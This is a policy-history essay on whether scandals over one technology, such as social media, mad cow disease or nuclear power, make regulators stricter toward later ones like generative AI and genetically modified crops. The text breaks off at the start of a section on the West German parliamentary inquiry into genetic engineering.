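# Do scandals about one technology make regulators stricter toward the next one?

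## What can carry over from one technology scandal to the next

Governments often write the rules for a new technology while they are still arguing about an older one, as they have recently with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code) and social media. On 16 May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened a hearing on AI in the Senate subcommittee he chaired. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," he said, listing online predators and the exploitation of children among the results. He said lawmakers now had a duty to act on AI before its dangers became real. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

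People have drawn similar connections before, most often between mad cow disease and Europe's later rules on genetically modified organisms, or GMOs (plants, animals or microbes whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory). The general term is spillover, which means that a controversy about one technology affects the attitudes, politics or rules around a different, later one.

A scandal spills over when it affects a technology other than the one that caused it. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, had an accident that probably killed nobody. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, nonetheless blamed it for stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power. Those effects all fell on the nuclear industry or its customers. A tougher rule for genetic engineering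 that traced back to the accident would be a spillover. Kasperson and colleagues also describe a Swiss recall of 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese. Worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by over 25%, to the dismay of French producers who had at first celebrated. This harmed innocent firms in another country, but it was not a spillover because it affected only the same kind of cheese.

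Political scientists also use "spillover" to describe how one policy success can lead to another. John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda in Washington, observed that a major policy change in one area could lead to changes in related areas when advocates managed to bring a winning coalition with them. The online note *Spill-over* reproduces Nikolaos Zahariadis's summary of the idea. A scandal is a failure, and it may leave many people angry without leaving a coalition that has ever won a vote.

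That is one reason to be careful about what "stricter" means. Strictness has four stages, and a spillover can show, or stop, at any of them:

- attention, when politicians hold hearings and give speeches;
- proposal, when somebody drafts a bill or a regulation;
- enactment, when it becomes law;
- enforcement, when an agency or a court applies it to a company.

Public distrust can precede all four without producing any of them. Blumenthal's remark belongs to the stage of attention. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, told the same hearing that a week earlier his committee had unanimously approved each of four bills on the abuse of children on social media. He said the issue had waited almost two decades, and the bills were still only proposals after the committee votes. Because an issue can reach the agenda without a law being adopted, Brookings' *From agenda setting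 to policy adoption* treats the two as separate questions. The delay between them can be very long in the United States. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott wrote in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?* (2009) that Congress updates most laws only in infrequent "windows", and that it may then leave the subject alone for years or decades.

### How the effect could travel

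Public distrust is probably the most obvious channel. Kasperson and colleagues proposed a mechanism for it, which they called the social amplification of risk. Scientists, journalists, campaigners, agencies and circles of friends pick up signals from an accident, strengthen or weaken them, and pass them on. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have effects far beyond the original injuries. In Kasperson and colleagues' account, these effects include lower public acceptance of other technologies and less trust in institutions.

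A train wreck may kill many people and cause little lasting alarm, because passengers think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a recombinant-DNA laboratory can cause far more alarm if people conclude that the experts do not understand the hazard and that worse is coming. This judgement about the experts could carry over to other technologies. Someone who has decided that officials hide dangers has a reason to doubt them about the next product as well, and Marchant and colleagues note that British regulators suffered long-term damage to their credibility after their false assurances about mad cow disease. However, the framework provides little evidence of spillover. Kasperson and colleagues wrote only that Three Mile Island "may" have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering, and Kasperson (2012) still wrote "may" about unrelated technologies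 24 years later.

Activists and their organisations can carry a controversy from one technology to the next even if the wider public has lost interest. The closest research concerns protest movements. Meyer and Whittier (1994), in *Social Movement Spillover*, studied how the women's movement influenced the American peace movement of the 1980s, which adopted, among other things, ways of organising designed to avoid hierarchy. They proposed that influence passed through coalitions between organisations, overlapping communities, shared personnel and changes in the wider environment. Their study did not involve scandals, but technology politics also has shared personnel. Nine days after Blumenthal's hearing, Carlton and Neikrie (2023), who worked on social media reform, published an article about AI, *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media*. They came from the Center for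 Humane Technology and from the Council for Responsible Social Media, an initiative of the campaign group Issue One.

They brought their existing programme, which called for rules on how companies design products, access for independent researchers, and measures against business models that depend on extracting users' data. They also argued that Congress could strengthen several pending bills to cover generative AI. Much of their case rested on fraud, election manipulation and unsuitable content for children. These are carried-over harms, meaning that people know them from an earlier technology and expect the new one to repeat them. Campaigners who move in this way save years of drafting, but they may also arrive with a fixed idea of the problem. Carlton and Neikrie conceded that public support for regulating social media had often failed to become policy.

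Lawmakers can also regret failing to regulate an earlier technology, even without pressure from voters. At the 2023 hearing, this regret was close to a consensus. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that Congress must not be as late with generative AI as it had been with social media. Durbin recalled that the government had been inclined to get out of the way of online platforms and give a new industry breathing space, and he did not want to repeat the mistake. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* described the session as feeling at times like an attempt to make up for earlier technology hearings.

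The lesson to draw from this regret is less settled. One possible lesson concerns speed. At a later hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal defined the mistake as "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Another concerns liability. Blumenthal, Durbin and the South Carolina Republican Lindsey Graham all brought up Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Graham described a mother who complains three times to a company about the bullying of her child, gets no answer, loses the child to suicide and cannot sue. A senator who cares about speed might accept a modest AI law if it came early, but that would hardly satisfy one who wants injured families to be able to sue. The AI bills that came after 2023 should show which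 lesson, if either, had any influence.

A scandal can also leave behind laws and agencies that outlast public memory of it. A law written for social networks may apply to a chatbot built into one. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation laws, covers existing legislation that regulates platforms offering generative AI as a feature. Older laws seem to have had only a modest effect on AI so far. According to *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026), attempts to apply consumer protection and accountability law to AI remain isolated and confined to a few jurisdictions.

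Laws made for an earlier technology can also lead to more lenient treatment of the next one. If courts had read Section 230 to cover chatbots, the rule that protects social media companies would have shielded AI companies from liability too. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Graham that his company was not claiming this protection, and the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that reproducing content differs from generating it. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to build on existing regulators, whereas Altman and Marcus agreed with Graham that AI needed a new one.

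Analogies are the loosest channel. In one morning, senators and witnesses compared AI with the printing press, the atom bomb, the Human Genome Project and Napster, the music-sharing service that cost many artists money. Graham wanted licences like those the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues for power plants. Industry also uses analogies, and sometimes rejects them. "This is not social media," Altman said, calling ChatGPT a "single-player experience" and arguing that its output does harm at scale only once people spread it elsewhere. Marchant and colleagues quote an Intel executive who urged Congress to keep nanotechnology from following the path of GMOs. In the executive's account, companies had deployed GMOs faster than anyone attended to their safety, and public concern had then held back the market.

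An analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that writers mostly use the comparison to borrow concepts, to learn which policies would fail, and to make ambitious proposals respectable. This is a reasonable defence of the scholarship against critics who object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is general-purpose and much harder to detect. But an analogy can be common in a debate and have little to do with the resulting law. Hatz adds that the European Union's AI Act draws on other frameworks, such as risk management from product safety law.

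### Why the order of events proves little

A government that regulates technology B strictly some years after a scandal about technology A may not be reacting to that scandal. Scandals are so frequent that almost any new technology arrives after one, and people remember the scandals that strict regulation followed and forget the rest. Even when the connection looks striking, at least four other explanations can account for it.

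One possibility is a common cause, a single factor that produces strictness toward both technologies, A and B. Low trust in government is the obvious candidate. Slovic, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, attributed conflicts over risk to participatory democracy itself, together with technological and social changes that systematically destroy trust. If that is right, B would have faced conflict even without A's scandal. Cultural outlook is another candidate. Mandel (2005), in *Technology Wars*, counted the benefits and risks that American interest groups listed in their own literature. Of 28 groups concerned with genetically modified products, 23 listed only benefits or only risks. The 13 groups concerned with nuclear power divided less sharply, but still substantially. Mandel attributes such conflicts partly to the values people use to judge risk. People who bring the same values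 to both subjects would take sides on GMOs even if there had never been a reactor accident.

The new technology may also have done harm of its own. Marcus told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, another that seemed to have played a part in a suicide, and a third that advised a supposed 13-year-old on lying to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. Those cases would have worried legislators even without the scandals over Facebook. When a new technology causes the same kind of harm as an old one, such as injury to a child, it is hard to tell how much regulators are reacting to the new harm and how much to the earlier scandal it reminds them of.

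Trade and commercial interests can also lead people to cite old scandals. A strict rule on a foreign product protects domestic producers, so they have good reason to bring up a past scandal in support of it. Something similar happens within a country. Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, mentioned Napster when she pressed Altman on whether songwriters would be paid when companies train AI on their work, but Nashville's music industry would have wanted payment even without that precedent.

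Finally, politicians may choose the analogy after they have chosen the policy. Foreign policy scholars have long worried about this. *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process* (Taylor and Rourke, 1995) tested whether memories of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, and of Vietnam had shaped the decisions of members of Congress. The same doubt applies to any senator who mentions social media. A lawmaker who has always favoured regulating large companies will find the comparison persuasive, but might have supported regulation without it.

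### What would count as evidence

Timing is the easiest check. If officials had drafted the strict rule for B before A's scandal broke, the scandal cannot have caused the rule, though it may have helped it pass. Opinion surveys from before and after the scandal allow the same check on public distrust of B, but the earlier surveys are often missing because few pollsters ask about a technology that the public has not yet heard of.

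Comparing countries is a better test. If the scandal matters, countries that lived through it should treat B more strictly than otherwise similar countries that did not, and the gap should open after the scandal. A comparison from the 2023 hearing points the other way. Blumenthal observed that Europe was ahead of the United States on social media and that the European Parliament was already acting on AI. If regret over inaction made legislators stricter, Congress had more to regret and should have moved first. Europe's standing willingness to regulate technology companies, a common cause of its action on both, fits the order better. Two cases cannot settle the question, though, and countries without a scandal of their own are not unaffected controls. After Three Mile Island, for example, operators all over the world shut down reactors for safety checks more often.

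Experiments address rival explanations most directly. A researcher can randomly assign people to read about either A's scandal or something neutral, then ask all of them how strictly the government should regulate B. Because the assignment is random, prior distrust cannot explain a difference between the groups. Foreign-policy scholars have tested analogies in a similar way, most recently in *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026). These experiments measure opinion, usually minutes after the reading, and several steps separate a shift in opinion from a new law.

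Researchers cannot randomly assign people to activism, so they have to rely on the records of organisations. *Social Movement Organizational Collaboration* used data on American protest groups from 1960 to 1995 to test whether groups that worked together adopted one another's tactics. It found that collaboration spread tactics, even after adjusting for the tendency of similar groups to collaborate. A similar study of technology campaigns would have to show that an organisation changed its position on one technology after working on another, not merely that it opposed both.

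The last kind of evidence is the content of the law, which bears most directly on enactment. If a statute on B copies definitions, duties or penalties from the response to A, it shows a link that a speech cannot. A lack of copying is also informative. According to *Brainrot* (2026), most policy proposals against social media addiction do not cover AI services, even though the worry about compulsive use applies to both. Copied text is limited evidence, though, because drafters borrow from whatever is at hand and a borrowed clause may be weak.

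### Four positions

Scholars and commentators have given four main answers, and more than one can hold for the same pair of technologies, because public attention may rise while legislation stalls. Some expect stricter rules for the next technology, because the public and its representatives no longer accept assurances of safety. Others expect lawmakers to aim the next rules at the harms of the last technology and so miss what is new about this one. A more sceptical group holds that the backlash (widespread or organised public opposition after a scandal) fades before anyone passes a law. This resembles the issue-attention cycle that Anthony Downs described in 1972, in which public concern rises quickly, then declines as people realise what solutions would cost. A fourth group thinks governments that have watched a backlash cripple one promising industry go easier on the next.

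## The view that scandals make the next rules stricter: European food scandals and genetically modified crops

The belief that a scandal makes the next rules stricter rests mainly on what happened in Europe in the 1990s. Within eight years Europeans learned that French officials had let haemophiliacs receive blood carrying HIV, that British ministers had been wrong to assure them that beef was safe, and that Belgian food contained dioxin, a toxic chemical. Midway through this period, American exporters began to ship GM soybeans and maize to Europe. The European Union had already approved several GM crops, but between October 1998 and May 2004 it approved no new ones and rewrote its law on them twice.

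David Vogel, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the best-known account of the connection, partly with Diahanna Lynch. In *The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States*, Vogel (2003) argued that a series of regulatory failures had undermined Europeans' confidence in the officials responsible for their safety, and that this helped make European rules more cautious. He also cited wider political support for caution and the growing powers of the EU, and admitted that any explanation was bound to be speculative.

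### How each scandal discredited official assurances

In the 1980s French haemophiliacs, who need clotting products made from donated blood, received products contaminated with HIV. The affair came to light in 1991. Critics accused officials of screening donors poorly and of delaying approval of an American blood test to benefit a French institute. Courts convicted three senior medical officials, and three former ministers, including a former prime minister, faced criminal charges. Counts of the dead differ, but Vogel's is more than 1,000. Haemophiliacs in several countries had received infected blood, but the infection rate was significantly higher in France, and many people there concluded that the state had put economic interests ahead of their health. This was a considerable shock because the French had traditionally regarded their public sector as highly competent.

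Mad cow disease, or BSE, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s through feed made from animal remains. The agriculture ministry insisted that it posed no danger to people. *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety* (Ansell and Vogel 2005) begins with the minister, John Gummer, who in 1990 publicly fed his four-year-old daughter a hamburger to show that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced ten cases of a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal human brain disease, and said that BSE was the probable source. The new form had killed 137 people in Britain by 2005. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had repeated the British assurance. It relied on a veterinary committee with a British chairman, and the committee's advice mostly reflected the British ministry's thinking, so the admission damaged the Commission as well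 as the British government.

In 1999 dioxin was found in food produced in Belgium. Shops across Europe removed Belgian products, and the Belgian government fell. According to Vogel, the scandal exposed a weakness in the EU's single market, which allows food from any member state to be sold in all the others, although no European institution could assure its safety. Shoppers in effect relied on inspectors in the country where the food was produced. A scare over Coca-Cola at about the same time turned out to have no scientific basis, which suggests that people had become quick to expect the worst.

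Stapleton (2017), in *From Mad Cows to GMOs*, treats the three scandals together as the political and cultural setting in which GMOs arrived. Her framework comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who argued that modern industry produces invisible, global risks as side effects and predicted that shared anxiety about them would create a new public solidarity. On this reading, people reacted to GMOs as one more product of a system that had already failed them.

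Vogel's argument depends more on the experts. Scientists had vouched for meat from cattle fed on animal remains, a practice that made farming more productive, and had not foreseen that it could harm people. Now scientists were vouching for GM crops, another new way of producing food. Once again, farmers and companies seemed to gain, while consumers saw only an added risk. Vogel quotes an official of Monsanto, the American company that led the market in GM seeds, who said "that wound still has not healed" about Britain's long denial that mad cow disease endangered people.

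What people worried about also fits this explanation. Many scientists on both sides of the Atlantic thought that the main risks of GM crops were environmental, and that the risks to human health were slight or non-existent. European debate nonetheless focused on whether the food was safe to eat. This fear seems to have carried over from the harm people had just seen beef cause.

Vogel reports that French ministers accepted nearly every recommendation of the country's new food safety agency because, after the scandal over blood products, they feared being accused again of endangering the public, and possibly being prosecuted. In November 2000, when more cattle infected with mad cow disease appeared in France, the government banned animal remains from the feed of all livestock without waiting for the agency's scientific assessment. If Vogel is right about the ministers' motives, this is a spillover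 in the strict sense, from blood products to livestock feed. But he infers those motives from their conduct, and mad cow disease alone would have given them a strong reason to act.

### How the EU stopped approving GM crops

GM soybeans made up only about 2% of the American harvest in 1996, the first year farmers grew them commercially. But the United States sent between a quarter and two-fifths of its soybeans to the EU, where more than half of all processed foods contained soy. Monsanto chose not to label the new beans, and exporters mixed them with the rest. The EU had approved them for import, but EuroCommerce, a retailers' trade association, demanded that the Americans keep the two kinds apart, and the German division of Unilever cancelled an order for 650,000 tonnes unless its suppliers could guarantee that none of the beans were modified.

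For two years the EU's response was uneven. In December 1996, nine months after the British admission about beef, the Commission approved a GM maize from a Swiss company against the wishes of several member states. In April 1997 the European Parliament asked the Commission to suspend the approval. A regulation on novel foods, in force from May 1997, required labels on GM foods whose characteristics differed from those of conventional foods. A second measure that September extended labelling to the GM soybeans and maize already on sale. Under pressure from protests, France and Britain also began to interpret existing law more broadly, requiring assessments of GM crops to cover the farming practices that came with them.

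EU approvals of GM crops stopped after October 1998, although no law had ordered a halt. Under the EU's procedure, a company applied to one national authority, other member states could object, and disputed applications went to a vote of governments. In June 1999 five governments, including France, Denmark and Italy, declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients along the supply chain. By Vogel's count, the EU had authorised eighteen GM crops for import or cultivation by September 2002, while the US Department of Agriculture had approved fifty.

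A 2001 directive then limited each consent to ten years, required companies to monitor their crops after sale, and obliged governments to consult the public. Two 2003 regulations required labels even when no test could find modified DNA in the finished food, with an exemption for accidental traces below 0.9%. They also gave the scientific assessment of GM food to the European Food Safety Authority, which EU leaders had agreed to create in December 2000 after the mad cow and dioxin scandals. The Commission ended the halt in May 2004 by allowing imports of a GM sweetcorn.

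Governments first applied the existing law more strictly, by refusing to approve anything under it, and only later enacted a stricter law, which is an unusual order. A historian who looked only at statutes would date the change to 2001, when companies had already gone more than two years without a new approval.

### What Europe already had before March 1996

The EU adopted its first directive on the release of GMOs in April 1990, a month before Gummer's hamburger and six years before the British admission. The directive was already cautious. Any crop altered by genetic engineering needed its own environmental assessment and authorisation, even if the resulting plant was ordinary. The Commission's environment department had drafted the directive over strong objections from the research department. It rested on the precautionary principle, the rule that regulators may act against a serious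 possible harm before science has established it. It also let each member state object to the sale of a product, and provisionally restrict an approved one if there was a justifiable reason to think it dangerous. Governments later used these powers to stop approvals. Most of the scandals came too late to have caused the directive, and some of its caution had other sources, such as the West German movement against nuclear power.

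Vogel is not quite consistent about how much this early law matters. He lists the 1990 rules on GM crops among the European policies that were stricter or more innovative than their American counterparts, but then writes that they "did not differ substantially" from American rules until opposition surfaced in 1996. Both statements can be defended if the first is about the text of the law and the second about its use. Europe had special rules for GMOs and the United States had none, but both were approving crops. The scandals may have changed how European governments used powers they already had.

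Other signs of European caution also predate the mad cow crisis. The EU banned growth hormones in beef in 1985, and its treaties made precaution a guiding principle of environmental policy in 1993. Ansell and Vogel call BSE the "triggering event" of Europe's conflict over food safety. That makes it a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. They add that disputes over hormones had already attracted considerable public attention. When a British company applied in 1994 to market a GM oilseed rape, Denmark and Austria objected, citing their own research on the contamination of local crops.

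Opinion surveys are even harder to reconcile with the simple version of this view. A 1995 consumer survey asked whether genetic engineering was a serious health hazard. The share who agreed was 85% in Sweden, 60% in Austria and 57% in Germany, but 39% in Britain, 38% in France and 21% in the United States. The transatlantic gap was already wide before the British government admitted that BSE might have infected people, and the two countries at the centre of the blood and beef scandals were among the least worried in Europe. In the late 1990s, surveys asked whether genetic modification was a serious risk in food. The British figure was again 39%, compared with 69% in Austria, 65% in Sweden, 50% in Germany and 14% in the United States. The questions differed, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign of a jump in Britain.

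Britons who already disliked GM food became more determined. The share who strongly opposed it rose from 29% to 40% between 1996 and 1998, which Vogel attributes to BSE. But in those two years the first unlabelled GM soybeans also arrived, the press attacked "Frankenstein" foods, and Monsanto ran an advertising campaign. During that campaign, in 1998, the share of British consumers with a negative opinion of GMOs rose from 44% to 51%. Any of these events could have hardened opinion, and I would not expect a survey of this kind to separate their effects, because everyone in Britain lived through all of them at once.

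The three scandals fit the timeline of GMO policy to different degrees. The blood affair broke in 1991, yet in 1996 the French agriculture ministry, with the backing of the main farmers' union, approved the sale of an insect-resistant GM maize. French policy changed only after the Green Party entered the government in 1997 and its leader, Dominique Voynet, became environment minister. If the blood affair affected GMO policy, it did so only after a change of government. The dioxin scandal came too late to start the halt in approvals, though it was only weeks old when the five governments made their declaration. Mad cow disease fits best, but approvals continued for two and a half years between the British admission and the halt, and the unlabelled soybeans arrived in that interval.

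The influence of scandals is easier to trace in institutions than in public opinion. After the mad cow crisis the Commission strengthened its consumer protection department, and in 2000 it moved the unit responsible for novel foods there from the industry department. Responsibility for these foods thus passed from officials who mainly promoted business to officials who mainly protected consumers. Governments also created the Food Safety Authority because of failures over beef and dioxin, and the 2003 law made it responsible for assessing GM food scientifically. This evidence comes from the content of the law, so it is harder to explain away than evidence from timing. However, an independent scientific body is not strict in itself, and the demanding parts of the 2003 rules, on labels and traceability, responded to complaints about GM soy and maize rather than beef.

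### The same crops in the United States

American farmers adopted GM crops faster than almost any earlier agricultural technology. The area they planted grew fifteenfold between 1996 and 1998, and by about 2000 more than half of the soybean crop was modified. The federal government had decided in the 1980s that existing laws were sufficient and that regulators should judge the product rather than the process used to make it. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found the first GM tomato as safe as an ordinary one and required no special label. American and European surveys of the period asked different questions, but they suggest a very large gap in trust. In these surveys, 90% of Americans believed what the Department of Agriculture said about biotechnology, while 12% of Europeans trusted their national regulators.

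Vogel takes the contrast as evidence that scandals matter, because the United States had suffered no recent failure of food regulation comparable to Europe's. A poll in January 1999 found 81% in favour of compulsory labels, and that year researchers at Cornell University reported that pollen from a GM maize could kill monarch butterfly larvae in laboratory tests. Congress held hearings, and members introduced a labelling bill in November. Frito-Lay, McDonald's and Gerber said that they would stop buying GM ingredients. The process reached two of the four stages, attention and proposal, but Congress passed no labelling law until 2016.

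But the United States had also had earlier scandals. Vogel lists the thalidomide affair of 1962, the toxic waste at Love Canal in the late 1970s, Three Mile Island and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 as counterparts to Europe's, and says that each led to significantly tighter standards. Most of those standards applied to the industry at fault. For example, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects, Congress toughened the approval of medicines. The lenient approach to biotechnology took shape within a decade of both Love Canal and Three Mile Island. If scandals in general made governments stricter toward whatever came next, American biotechnology companies should have faced stricter rules. Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that a beef scandal is more relevant to genetically modified tomatoes than a waste dump is, but this narrows the view from a general law to a claim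 about similar products.

Party politics offers a different explanation of the American side. The Scholars Strategy Network, an organisation of academics that publishes policy briefs, points to the Republicans' sharp move to the right after 1990 and to American procedures that increasingly require very strong scientific proof before a new rule can bind business. European conservatives did not make a similar move. On the European side, Sweden, Finland and Austria, which all had strong environmental traditions, joined the EU in 1995. Two of them had shown the greatest alarm about genetic engineering in that year's survey. Their entry would have made EU policy on GMOs more cautious even without Britain's BSE crisis.

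American regulators also responded strictly to a scandal abroad. The United States kept its ban on British beef after the EU had lifted its own, and it refused blood from donors who had spent six months or more in the United Kingdom, a restriction that no European country had imposed when Vogel wrote. Americans had not lost trust in their officials over BSE, which suggests that a government can regulate strictly even when its own regulators have not been discredited.

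### Trade protection and pressure from retailers

A simpler explanation for American farmers was that European governments were using food scandals as an excuse to protect their own farmers. The American share of Europe's maize imports fell from 86% in 1995 to 12% in 1999, a loss of about $200 million a year, largely because the EU had approved fewer varieties than the United States. The beef hormone dispute seemed to be a precedent, since the United States and Canada complained that the EU's ban was disguised protectionism. As Ansell and Vogel recount, the World Trade Organization found that the ban was not protectionist but lacked scientific support, and it allowed the two countries to retaliate.

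Protectionism probably doesn't explain the GMO rules, because they did little to help European producers. The EU grew between 6% and 12% of the soybeans it used, so it had little domestic industry to protect, and it was already close to self-sufficient in maize. Farmers used most of both crops as animal feed, and import restrictions tended to raise their costs. Monsanto lost the European market, but so did European seed companies such as Novartis, AgrEvo and Zeneca, which were among the leading inventors of GM crops. Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, worried publicly that the restrictions were harming European biotechnology.

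Trade mattered more as a source of anger. When the United States put punitive duties on Roquefort cheese, mustard and foie gras in retaliation for the hormone ban, farmers led by José Bové took tractors to a half-built McDonald's in Millau, in south-west France. Bové's union had already protested against GM maize in 1998, so the trade dispute did not start its opposition to GMOs, but it gave farmers who opposed both hormones and GMOs a new grievance against the United States. Monsanto was American and had declined to label its beans, which made it easy to present GM food as something a foreign company was forcing on Europeans.

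Retailers are harder to classify. The frozen food chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, announced products free of GM soy in 1998. Sainsbury's and other British supermarkets followed with their own brands, and by 2000 shops in the EU had almost no GM food left to label. Supermarkets were nervous partly because the beef market had just collapsed, so mad cow disease may have affected GMOs through commercial pressure. Another reading is that the scandals were not needed to explain the law, which confirmed what companies had already done to satisfy customers. In the United States, large food companies also dropped GM ingredients, but no law followed. In Europe, campaigners could turn commercial pressure into a blocked vote, because any one of fifteen governments could raise an objection that the others then had to deal with.

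### Whether caution varies by continent or by risk

Vogel's account of GMOs is part of a larger thesis, summarized in The Regulatory Review, that American rules on health, safety and the environment were usually stricter than European ones from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have more often been stricter since. We would expect such a shift if scandals had made European governments more cautious across the board. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, and several colleagues doubted that the shift had happened. They objected that Vogel and others had relied on famous cases, which are a poor guide to the thousands of risks that governments regulate.

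Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compared how strictly Europe and the United States regulated a random sample of 100 risks. They drew the sample from 2,878 distinct risks, which remained after they merged duplicates among nearly 12,000 entries from published lists. Two of the researchers scored each sampled risk for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving +1 if Europe had the stricter rule, −1 if the United States did, and 0 for a tie. They also weighted each score by their confidence in it. The average over all risks and years was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them, and neither differed significantly from zero, although the trends for individual risks varied widely.

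| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift toward relatively stricter European rules | 21 |
| Shift toward relatively stricter American rules | 14 |
| Oscillating or other | 12 |

Only five of the 21 shifts toward Europe were complete reversals, with the United States stricter at the start and Europe stricter at the end. The overall change was equivalent to a reversal on three to six risks out of a hundred. Hammitt and colleagues concluded that there was at most a slight move toward European caution after 1990, and that policy depended heavily on the particular risk.

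They acknowledge weaknesses in their method. They scored a risk as a tie when they lacked information, and for 12 of the 33 permanent ties they had found no regulation on either side. They gave trivial and deadly risks equal weight. They also recorded when a rule became law but not how officials applied it, so the count could miss a halt like the one in GM approvals, which governments imposed without a statute. If a scandal made only enforcement stricter, the effect would be hard to see in these figures.

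Vogel replied that his thesis concerned important risks to health and safety caused by business. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) applied that restriction to their own sample of 100 risks in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*. At least 80 of the risks came directly or indirectly from business, including all five reversals, so the share of reversals rose from 5% to about 6%. Weighting the risks by importance would not obviously support the thesis either, because there had been greater American caution since 1990 about tobacco and fine particles in the air, arguably the deadliest risks that either side had studied. Within food and agriculture alone, they found seven patterns, and Vogel's reversal was only one of them.

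On this evidence, Europe's scandals did not make its regulation stricter in general, so the broad version of the view is probably wrong. But Wiener and colleagues agree with Vogel that Europe became more cautious than the United States about GM food. They attribute differences in caution between risks to specific crises, the public's response to them, and the people and institutions involved. That explanation is compatible with a limited spillover from beef to GM food, but also with the possibility that GM food, which reached Europe unlabelled and offered shoppers nothing they wanted, would have met resistance there anyway.

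## The view that old scandals supply the wrong questions: nuclear power and genetic engineering in West Germany

According to a second view, people who have lived through one kind of accident look for the same kind in the next technology and overlook what is new about it, so their rules can be strict and still guard against the wrong harm. An AI law that dealt only with the harms of social media would be an example. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) make a related complaint about AI policy in general. They describe an "analogy trap", in which officials treat AI as a product, platform or piece of infrastructure because they already have laws for those things. They concede that institutions often learn successfully by analogy, but think AI now differs too much from the technologies those laws were written for.

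People have a practical reason to think this way, because a critic who must prove a danger can only point to harms that have already occurred. In *Die Bundestags-Enquete zur Gentechnik*, a critical study of the West German parliament's inquiry into genetic engineering, Gill (1991) pointed out that demanding empirical proof therefore makes it impossible to say anything about what is fundamentally new.

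West Germany is a good place to test the view because its dispute over genetic engineering began about ten years after a mass movement against nuclear power, and some of the same people took part in both. The historian Joachim Radkau, who had belonged to the anti-nuclear public himself, compared the two controversies stage by stage in *Learning from Chernobyl for the fight against genetics?*, a chapter in Martin Bauer's collection *Resistance to new technology* (1995). He concluded that the German movement against genetic engineering would hardly have been imaginable without the belief that the two technologies were alike.

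Scientists compared the two fields long before the protesters did. Hermann Joseph Muller, a founder of modern genetics, did so in 1916 to show how much both might achieve. In 1977 Erwin Chargaff, a pioneer of genetics who had become one of its critics, called splitting the atom and manipulating genes the two greatest deeds of his time, and probably its two greatest misdeeds. Americans who made the comparison were mostly thinking of the atomic bomb, while Germans were thinking of nuclear power stations.

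### From Wyhl to Gorleben

Polls in the 1950s already showed that most West Germans were pessimistic about nuclear energy, but they had almost no public voice. Of about 20,000 press articles on the subject between 1970 and 1974, only 123 mentioned any criticism.

In February 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned nuclear power station at Wyhl, in the south-west. Local people had the traditional grievance that industry would spread into a farming area. The occupation was a new tactic, and it attracted left-wing activists who had paid little attention to nuclear energy until then. To fight particular projects, they had to learn how the technology worked, and they discovered the special risks of fast breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, and of reprocessing plants, which recover usable material from spent fuel.

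In the same month, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. The meeting opened the American debate on genetic engineering, but German activists ignored it. Radkau recalls that they were completely occupied with the mysteries of nuclear technology. The nuclear controversy seems to have delayed the genetic one at first. In 1979 the federal government planned a law on gene technology, but industry and scientists stopped it before the public became involved. At that time, most German environmentalists even had some sympathy for biotechnology, because it promised to use less energy than conventional chemistry.

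By then the anti-nuclear movement's main target was a reprocessing plant planned for Gorleben, in Lower Saxony. The state's Christian Democratic government stopped the project in the spring of 1979, at the time of the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident alone may not explain the decision, since the plant was controversial even within the nuclear industry. Radkau also attributes much of the movement's success to economics and bureaucracy. West Germany had plenty of coal, its electricity companies had never been very enthusiastic about nuclear power, and its decentralised licensing system let local objectors slow projects down. Campaigners against another technology could not count on these advantages, even if they copied the site occupations.

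The movement began to decline after Gorleben. A parliamentary commission took over the energy issue, and many protesters joined the new peace movement. When peace activists then opposed a replacement plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, they tended to overestimate the military motives behind German nuclear policy. This is a small example of the error the view predicts, since the activists applied a question from one campaign to another, where it was less useful.

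### An inquiry whose chairman rejected the comparison

Genetic engineering became a national issue around 1984, when the federal government began to support it on a large scale. The Greens asked the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, for a commission that would propose ways of stopping genetic experiments, with a list of exceptions. The Social Democrats wanted one that would examine "chances and risks", and their version largely prevailed. Nine members of parliament and eight outside experts started work in August 1984.

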